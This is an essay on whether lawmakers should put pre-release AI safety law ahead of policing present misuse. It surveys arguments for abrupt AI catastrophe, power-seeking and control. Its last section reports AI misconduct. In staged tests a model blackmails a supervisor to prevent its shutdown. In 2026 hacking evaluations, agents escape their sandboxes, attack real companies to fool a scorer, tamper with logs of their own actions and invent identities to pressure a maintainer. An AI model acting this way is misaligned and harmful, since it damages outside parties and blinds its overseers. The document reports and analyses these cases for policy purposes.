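# Should Lawmakers Put AI Extinction Risk Ahead of Present Misuse? The Decisive Hypothesis and the Case for Safety Law Before Release

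## What is the decisive hypothesis, and what choice does it put to a legislator?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or do damage from which humanity never recovers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) traces the worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who hinted in 1863 that machines might come to dominate people, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control. Legislators now weigh this risk against the present misuse of AI, which people already use to defraud and impersonate others.

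A legislator who takes both dangers seriously will not have enough resources to address both fully. A committee can hear only so many bills in a session, and its staff and budget are fixed. Suppose two bills come before it. One requires companies to do certain safety work before releasing a powerful AI model. The other funds investigators, technical staff and a reporting system to find and stop harmful uses of models already on the market. The committee may well pass both eventually, but one will get the first hearings and the larger share of the money.

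Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same shortage. They asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, because resources are finite and few earlier surveys had compared one AI risk with another. Without such a comparison, attention tends to follow the strongest pressure, and legislators face pressure in both directions. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, points out that the harms of existing systems are easier to see and often affect politicians personally, as deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) do. That favours the bill on misuse. Some critics complain of the opposite pressure, saying that elites' theatrical preoccupation with doom crowds out concrete harms. Neither pressure is a reason to put one bill first, but the decisive hypothesis is at least the start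 of an argument for taking the bill on releases first.

### Two hypotheses about how AI could end in catastrophe

Kasirzadeh states the decisive hypothesis for artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human capabilities. It holds that the existential risk from such systems is the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She builds on the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes as describing a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that adds up to something bad. For Ord, a true existential catastrophe is the moment when humanity fails.

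Kasirzadeh adds that her distinction applies equally to AI that falls short of superintelligence but has extreme capabilities in a narrow field, provided that people cannot control it. The word "abrupt" describes the event and leaves open how long the preparation takes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who have tried to estimate humanity's chances of surviving AI, give the example of AI systems that gain power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. A legislator could have years of warning before such an event, or none.

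Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions, each survivable, weaken economies, political institutions and public trust until some trigger causes a collapse that society cannot reverse. She illustrates it with an imagined breakdown in 2040. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk, because a few people control the weapons and could start it on purpose. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank causes and which follows years in which the system absorbs each shock while its reserves run down unnoticed. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

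She then proposes a way of governing AI under each hypothesis. For decisive risk she proposes centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict development protocols and a coordinated emergency response. If one system could disrupt everything at once, she argues, somebody needs to see the whole situation and have the authority to act quickly. For accumulative risk she proposes distributed monitoring, in which separate bodies each watch one sector, share what they find and look for the point at which accumulated damage becomes critical. Vredenburgh adds a tool from banking, the stress test, which central banks have used since the 2008 financial crisis to simulate sudden shocks and see which banks would fail. Nobody has yet worked out how to run one on a society's exposure to AI.

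Kasirzadeh recommends a tiered combination of distributed monitoring for the slow danger and central oversight of advanced development for the fast one. This is sensible, but a committee that accepts both tiers must still decide which to build first and how much to spend on it. The match with the two bills is also rough. A national law on releases is a small part of anything resembling a non-proliferation regime, and an office that catches fraudsters may learn very little about whether public trust is wearing away, which a monitor of accumulative risk would need to know.

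### Existential and catastrophic risk

Much of the confusion in legislative debate comes from treating "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" as interchangeable. An existential catastrophe is permanent, and extinction is the plainest case, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. In a 2019 talk, Ord called these outcomes a world in ruins and a world in chains, and grouped them with extinction because they too are permanent.

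Permanence is hard to verify. Greaves notes that someone living just after a global totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and so, on one natural definition, could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened. A legislator can confirm a fraud wave from police records, but would have no comparable evidence of an existential catastrophe before the event or for a long time after it.

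Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from which people may recover, but researchers disagree widely about how large. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, or about 800 million people today. Saeri and colleagues use, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. By Grey and Segerie's figures, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 50 and 100 million people, at least 50 times Saeri and colleagues' death threshold, and humanity recovered.

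So an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may be thinking of a severe financial crisis. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds to the confusion by treating "catastrophic and existential risks" as a single category. The difference matters for law because people can investigate a recoverable disaster, compensate the victims and write better rules. Grey and Segerie argue that existential risk demands prevention because society could not learn from the mistake afterwards. Their argument doesn't apply to a $100 billion loss, from which society can recover.

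### The two bills, and a common confusion about them

The bill on releases is an example of pre-deployment safety law, which sets legal duties that a developer must meet before releasing a model. For example, a developer might have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, and withhold it if the results cross a threshold that the developer or regulator set in advance. Misuse monitoring means finding and responding to harmful use after release. Here, the law might require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, which would share the details so that other companies could block the same method.

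Neither bill would duplicate much existing work. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries, using data up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling risk at deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The sample is small, and the assessors relied on public information.

AI can cause harm through misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with an AI system, or through loss of control, where the system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Monitoring and the bill on releases differ in when somebody intervenes. Each cause can call for action at either moment, so neither measure is limited to one cause.

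| Cause of harm | Action before release | Action after release |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The developer tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and holds it back or limits it if so. | A platform spots a fraud ring using the model, closes its accounts and alerts the police. |
| Loss of control | The developer tests whether the model deceives its testers or resists shutdown, and fixes this before release. | Operators watch the running system, and roll it back or shut it down if it acts outside its instructions. |

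Misuse is sometimes detected too late to prevent the harm. Using AI to make a biological weapon is plainly misuse, since a person decides to kill, but detecting the weapon after an outbreak has begun is too late. The problem is worse if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, because the developer cannot then recall it. Saeri and colleagues put the use of AI as a weapon and AI with dangerous capabilities in separate risk categories, but they concede in a footnote that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

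AI-aided bioterrorism also fits both hypotheses. Kasirzadeh lists it among the slowly building threats in her accumulative scenario, but an engineered disease that killed nearly everyone within a year would be abrupt, whoever released it.

The World Internet Conference offers a better way to sort harms, by how they unfold rather than by their cause. Its report recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for effects that build up over years. Where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it says the developer should test before deployment and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down the system. Under this scheme, a bioweapon and a runaway system both call for work before release, and everyday fraud mostly does not.

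The scheme still has a gap, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public, a practice known as internal deployment. If the danger is loss of control, it could arise during those months, and a duty due on the day of release would come too late.

### Four claims that all have to hold

The decisive hypothesis, as Kasirzadeh defines it, contains no probability and no date. It concerns a possibility. Someone could accept every word of it and still vote to deal with fraud first. To get from the hypothesis to a priority for the bill on releases, a legislator needs four claims, which later sections test:

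1. An abrupt, unrecoverable catastrophe caused by AI is possible.
2. It is probable enough to compete with harms that are already happening.
3. It is near enough that the law cannot wait.
4. A law that applies before release would lower its probability.

If any one of them fails, the hypothesis does not justify the priority, even if the other three hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe over the life of a law is 1%, and the law removes a tenth of it. The absolute risk reduction, the number of percentage points by which the law lowers the risk, is then 0.1. Now suppose the chance is 20%, but developers can satisfy the law without becoming any safer. The reduction is then zero, so the case for the law is weaker even though catastrophe is more likely. A debate that deals only with how likely catastrophe is will miss this.

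Critics of the hypothesis often attack different items on the list. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of speakers on AI risk into chains of premises. Five speakers held that other threats, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, are more credible, and two thought it illegitimate to put any probability on AI doom. Both positions challenge "probable enough". Two more speakers thought advanced AI too distant, or its arrival too uncertain, for existential risk to dominate current priorities. None of these objections addresses whether a law would work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a more basic argument, that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power. It notes that doubts about this argument may make other causes relatively more attractive, from immediate AI harms to poverty and global health.

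"Probable enough" also leaves open whether to judge the risk from each model or from all models together. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, the rule that a decision-maker should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Each new model may add so little risk that the rule never applies to it, while all the models together add a great deal, and the rule does not specify which risk to judge. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the total must cross any sensible limit at some point, even if nobody can identify when. Judging the combined risk seems right for a legislator, because a statute governs every release for as long as it stands, but a regulator deciding on a single model is in a harder position.

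The hypothesis requires the danger to be near because legislators have limited time and money. If the danger is decades away, a committee could deal with fraud this year and model testing in five years, and lose little. Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that waiting is so harmless: each further year of development builds AI deeper into society and makes it harder to withdraw. The best time to legislate may therefore be soon, even if the danger is far off.

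Ord thinks existential risk may be the central issue of our time, but he too considers more than probability. In the same talk he said that priorities also depend on how tractable and neglected a problem is, and he favoured a portfolio of causes weighted towards the most important. He was advising people on their work and donations, and a legislature has other obligations, including to the victims of crimes already committed. But his test of tractability is much like asking whether the law would lower the risk.

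The bill on releases can also be justified without the decisive hypothesis. A pathogen that killed 2 million people would leave humanity's long-term prospects largely intact, and most legislators would still want a developer to have checked whether its model could help someone make one. The hypothesis adds the larger claim that the worst outcome is permanent. Anyone who uses it to put the fraud bill second has to defend all four claims, and cannot rely on the probability of the smaller disaster to do so.

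## Why would AI cause a single unrecoverable catastrophe, and where is the argument disputed?

The best-known argument that AI could cause such a catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in a 2012 article and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It concerns loss of control rather than misuse, because it depends on what goals AI systems have. In outline, it has five premises:

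1. Developers will build AI systems that surpass people at planning and research.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from what their makers intended.
3. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the systems will tend to pursue both.
4. Such a system could defeat people's attempts to stop it.
5. People could not reverse the result.

Bostrom's most famous illustration, which Kasirzadeh retells, is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips, without any malice.

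Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more cautious version of the argument. He considers systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. He argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) such systems will be feasible; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some will seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

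Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They regard this outcome as close to certain unless governments stop the work, whereas Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise and asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

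### Will AI surpass people, and how suddenly?

Carlsmith expects machines to be able to surpass people because the human brain works within tight limits. It has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor completes about 2 billion cycles a second. He is more cautious about what greater intelligence would bring. He responds to the common argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer by pointing out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

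Some critics doubt that "more intelligent than humans" has a definite meaning, since intelligence covers many abilities that may not add up to a single quantity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, answer that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. They borrow an idea from Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability running large parts of the economy and its weapons. This answer keeps the premise but somewhat weakens the case for a sudden disaster, because people would have to hand over all those jobs first and might notice trouble along the way.

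Much of the disagreement about suddenness concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Once AI can do this research itself, each improvement could make the next one come sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the work, that each doubling of its ability also doubles its research speed, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If every doubling needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and in theory the system's ability grows without limit within two years. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

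The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), argues that the runaway version rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find, and a process moves no faster than its slowest necessary step. A laboratory whose AI writes code instantly still has to wait for its experiments to run. Defenders reasonably reply that growth doesn't have to go on forever. A few quick doublings before bottlenecks slow progress might be enough to put one system far ahead of everything people could use against it. The answer depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which neither side can settle from first principles.

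Carlsmith called the plausibility of very rapid growth "a very open question" and designed his argument not to depend on such growth. Slow growth would still weaken the premise that nobody could stop the system, because governments and companies would have time to learn from smaller failures.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider the objection that larger language models will never learn to plan well, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. They reply that such obstacles may matter over the next few decades but hardly over millennia. This is reasonable in a paper about humanity's survival over thousands of years, but the case for putting the bill on releases first requires showing that the danger is near, and the reply doesn't show that.

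### Would the systems have the wrong goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. The thesis implies that intelligent machines are not guaranteed to be good, but it gives no reason to expect them to be bad.

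Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that the argument relies on two different kinds of intelligence. In their view, a system would need general intelligence to outwit humanity, and that includes the ability to reflect on its own goals, whereas orthogonality is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding the means to a fixed end. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists their paper as one of the few scholarly works that make a systematic case against existential risk from AI. An example from Carlsmith can serve as a reply. If programmers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not convince it that it ought to win. In the same way, a system could understand every criticism of its goal and still pursue it.

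Researchers have documented two ways an AI can learn a wrong goal. First, developers may reward something slightly different from what they want. One program, which scored points for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Second, a goal that worked in training can produce bad results in other settings. A program trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when surrounded by keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

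In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but doubts that they would become catastrophic. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal but would not cause a disaster. The argument requires a system that gives so little weight to people, or so much to something else, that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity. Many of the recorded failures come from very simple programs, whereas language models understand a good deal about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

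The exchange is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. It shows that the model can give the right answer, but Thorstad observes that a system with the goal of disempowering people would be unlikely to reveal it. The exchange still counts against the paperclip story, in which a machine is highly capable in every other way but fails to understand what its owners meant.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on such a machine. They argue that developers never write a goal into a modern AI system. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and it may end up with preferences that match their wishes only under training conditions. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply none. An AI system could likewise understand exactly what its makers wanted and pursue something else.

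Cappelen and colleagues suggest a more ordinary source of conflict. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, often at the expense of rivals, so developers have a commercial reason to build systems that serve some people's interests against others'. This seems to lead to competition rather than extinction, but it makes developers less likely to build systems with no stake in human conflicts.

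### Would they seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those aims. Thorstad thinks that this inference hides two large steps, and separates three claims:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
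- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, and most people find the prospect unappealing. Showing that power is useful is therefore far from enough to establish the third claim, which must be true for the catastrophe to happen.

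Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to formalize this mathematically. They define the power of a situation, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They prove that situations with more options give at least as much power under most goals. For example, if a program can shut itself down or settle in any of three rooms, and rewards are shuffled among these four outcomes, the best reward will be in one of the rooms three times out of four. In those cases, the program does better by avoiding shutdown.

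Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at everyone else's expense. He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the program only counts sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the same mathematics implies that under most goals the program should enter it and stay. If that is right, developers have an easy fix. If it is wrong because any intelligent system would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

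His last objection is that developers do not pick an AI system's goals at random. Upbringing has a lot to do with why someone would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, so that preference is not just luck. Training may shape an AI system's preferences in the same way.

These objections are persuasive against the claim Thorstad attacks, that power-seeking follows almost automatically from intelligence. They do not show that power-seeking is unlikely, and Carlsmith's weaker version requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. Even a few dangerous systems can justify precautions. But if only a few turn dangerous, the argument has to explain how they would overcome everyone else, including people with well-behaved AI systems of their own.

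### Could people stop it?

Carlsmith describes several ways a system might gain power. It could pay, persuade or threaten people into working for it, coordinate with copies of itself, interfere in politics or develop weapons. He argues that this would be worse than an ordinary accident because the system would work against the clean-up, which nuclear contamination does not do, even though it is hard to contain.

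Even so, he does not think success is certain. A system that stole money or seized infrastructure might fail and frighten governments into recalls, new laws or bans. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States in a similar way. But he explains how correction could fail. Capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from the failures. Safer systems might cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Or a system might behave well long after its release because open resistance would not yet be worth the risk.

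Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed case that people would keep control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption moves only as fast as organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, the need for safety slows adoption further.

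Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for controlling a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world around it, rather than its intelligence. People may be unable to limit how intelligent a system becomes, but they can decide which accounts it may use, which actions need human approval and what cuts it off if it misbehaves. They would also expect it to succeed at small jobs before trusting it with large ones. Nobody would give the paperclip machine a factory, because a system that took orders so literally would already have failed at something minor.

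This is a strong answer to the scenario in which someone gives a new, untested AI system sweeping power. It is weaker against a system that escapes from its developer's own computers during internal deployment, because that system doesn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt it. Success at small jobs also proves little if the system can tell that it is being tested, which researchers now check for in existing models. The controls also last only as long as people keep them, and a company that lets its AI act without approval may get work done faster than a rival that requires approval.

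Yudkowsky and Soares add that practice on weaker systems may not help, because the first system capable of killing everyone would also be the first real test of the safeguards against such a system, and if they failed there would be no second attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have many attempts, at gradually rising stakes. They favor making society better able to absorb failures over restricting who has the technology. That approach is closer to the bill on misuse than to the bill on releases.

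### Could people undo the result?

Extinction is irreversible, but it is less clear that losing power to AI would be. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might choose to share power with it rather than do either. He doubts this arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would keep trying to increase its share.

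Even a permanent loss of human power might not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith counts it as one, but concedes that people who expect the AI systems to create a good future could disagree. Cappelen and colleagues do not count a future in which AI systems rule but leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives. The two papers' probabilities are therefore not interchangeable, even though both are called existential risk.

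### What happens when the premises are multiplied

Carlsmith gets his overall estimate by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. Small changes add up quickly. With all six at 0.9, and then all six at 0.6:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.05

Someone who finds every premise more likely than not can still arrive at a one-in-20 chance of catastrophe, and two people who differ only moderately on each premise can disagree elevenfold about the result. Carlsmith estimated the chance at about 5% in 2021 and later raised it to more than 10%. In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he explained that trying low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%.

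The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each premise has a probability of 0.9, and an even chance that it is easy to control, in which case each has a probability of 0.3. Each premise on its own then has a probability of 0.6, and multiplying these gives 0.05. The correct answer is the average of the two cases, about 0.27, which is more than five times as high. The premises are correlated, so if the first turns out to be true, AI is probably hard to control, and your probability for the second should rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

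Carlsmith's premises can also be negatively correlated. An AI system that did $1 trillion of damage would make the fourth premise true but might provoke a crackdown that kept the fifth from coming true.

Some readers of Carlsmith's draft thought that splitting the argument into so many stages would lower the estimate regardless of the truth. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole has risks too, because it hides how many things must go wrong together. He doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk, and he added a version with fewer steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related objection that Carlsmith, by asking how humanity might fail to avoid catastrophe, may have led readers to overlook how much has to go right for anyone to be safe.

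### Four ways to survive, and the policies that suit them

Cappelen and colleagues begin by asking how humanity could survive AI. They find four main ways, and argue that each faces a serious obstacle and calls for a different policy.

| How humanity survives | Main obstacle | Policy that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientists never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. | Rapid progress, and the money and talent behind it, suggest that they will. | Concentrate on lesser harms, such as malfunctions and misinformation. |
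| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to such AI. | Developers are in a race, and each gains by continuing. | Use accidents to win support for a ban, and prefer liability after harm to licences before release. |
| Alignment: powerful AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity. | AI and people compete for resources and for control. | Pay for alignment research, and treat AI systems as partners, perhaps with rights. |
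| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks accumulate. | Pay for tools to detect and disable such systems, and try hard to prevent accidents. |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the previous ways have failed. If each way has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each it is one in 10,000, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90% figures unreasonably confident. They point out that even someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will hold must put the chance that alignment or oversight works at 75% or more to keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%.

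Those figures cover a few thousand years, which matters especially for oversight. If safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 63% over 1,000 years but only about 1% over ten. So a 5% risk over the whole period doesn't mean a 5% risk during the life of a statute.

The policies matter more for the choice between the two bills. Somebody who expects a technical plateau has every reason to take up misuse first, while somebody who puts their hope in oversight has good reason to support testing and licences before release. The cultural plateau is harder to match to a bill, because its supporters may agree that AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose the bill on releases. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. With no disaster to alarm them, governments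 let development continue, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. On this reasoning, a law that prevents the smaller accident could also prevent the ban that would have saved everyone.

The reasoning is too speculative to justify leaving people unprotected. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and hasn't led to a general ban on the devices that cause it, and they don't conclude that governments should let any particular accident happen. Vredenburgh also raises the moral objection that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the accident's victims as a mere means to other people's safety.

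She also finds a gap in the four-part scheme. A technical plateau would stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity by itself, but accumulative risk could still build up through weaker systems. A legislator confident that superintelligence will never arrive would still have to deal with that danger.

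## What have tests and incidents shown about AI acting outside human control?

Researchers can at least partly check some of these premises against existing AI systems. They stage tests in which a model has a reason to misbehave. They also learned a good deal by accident in the summer of 2026, when AI systems under test broke into the computers of real organisations. Developers publish their own ratings of the danger from their models.

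A staged test can show that a model will do something under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. An incident shows that a model did it outside an invented scenario, though usually in circumstances nobody planned. A company's rating of its own model is an informed opinion, but the company has an interest in selling the model.

### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a study, *Agentic Misalignment*. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated scenarios, many set in fictional companies, with obstacles between the model and its goal. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its shutdown. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the study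 sometimes resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or similar conduct, though they would normally refuse harmful requests.

Critics call these scenes contrived, and they have a point. The researchers designed them so that the model needed to commit the harmful act to reach its goal. Few office assistants will ever learn that they are being replaced just when they hold damaging information about their supervisor, and a model in that position may simply be continuing a story whose next step is obvious. Some models can also recognise a test. The blackmail rate in such a scene is therefore very weak evidence of the rate in an ordinary office.

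The result still matters despite this objection. A developer who trains a model to refuse blackmail wants it to refuse in strange situations too, and in these tests models sometimes didn't. The study could not show whether a model would take comparable action against real people.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. They got online anyway, set up a message board on one of OpenAI's servers and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for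 other developers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

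According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI's customers lost no data.

In late July, Fortune (2026) gave the first explanation of the attack, reporting that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By METR's account, however, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden data. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained by the wrong route. Many had tasks for which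 no right route existed. So they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to beat, and the attack gained them nothing.

The agents understood that they were breaking the rules. Some called the attack unethical and left the message board, but METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active there as the attack began quickly joined in, some perhaps only briefly. At least a fifth of the agents in its sample also showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. They reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than people, but a falsified record would also deceive a person who read it.

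OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. By its own account, one of its teams saw in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it could continue. After the agents' activity knocked out a server on 4 July, OpenAI removed their access and repaired the server. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

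METR's investigation had limits that matter for anyone drafting a law based on it. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, as Fortune (2026) also pointed out. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Because the records were so long, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

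### Other breaches came to light within days

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. These runs were also hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

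In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library removed it, and one of them gave Claude a way into a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped after identifying the target as real.

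Anthropic first judged this to be closer to an operational mistake than to a fault in the models, because they had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning the incidents from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue. Opus 4.7 had recognised that a company was real and assumed that it was a legitimate target, but it attacked much less often when the rerun included hints that nobody had authorised an attack. The research model may have behaved well only by luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

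That reversal should make people careful with any statement about an AI system's motives, including METR's. Investigators rely a good deal on the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Anthropic concedes that in July it took this reasoning too much at face value. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to escape oversight.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before and after release, had similar incidents in the same month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how agents tried to slip malicious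 code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the person who ran it into accepting the code. The attempts failed, and according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, AISI knows of no harm to anybody.

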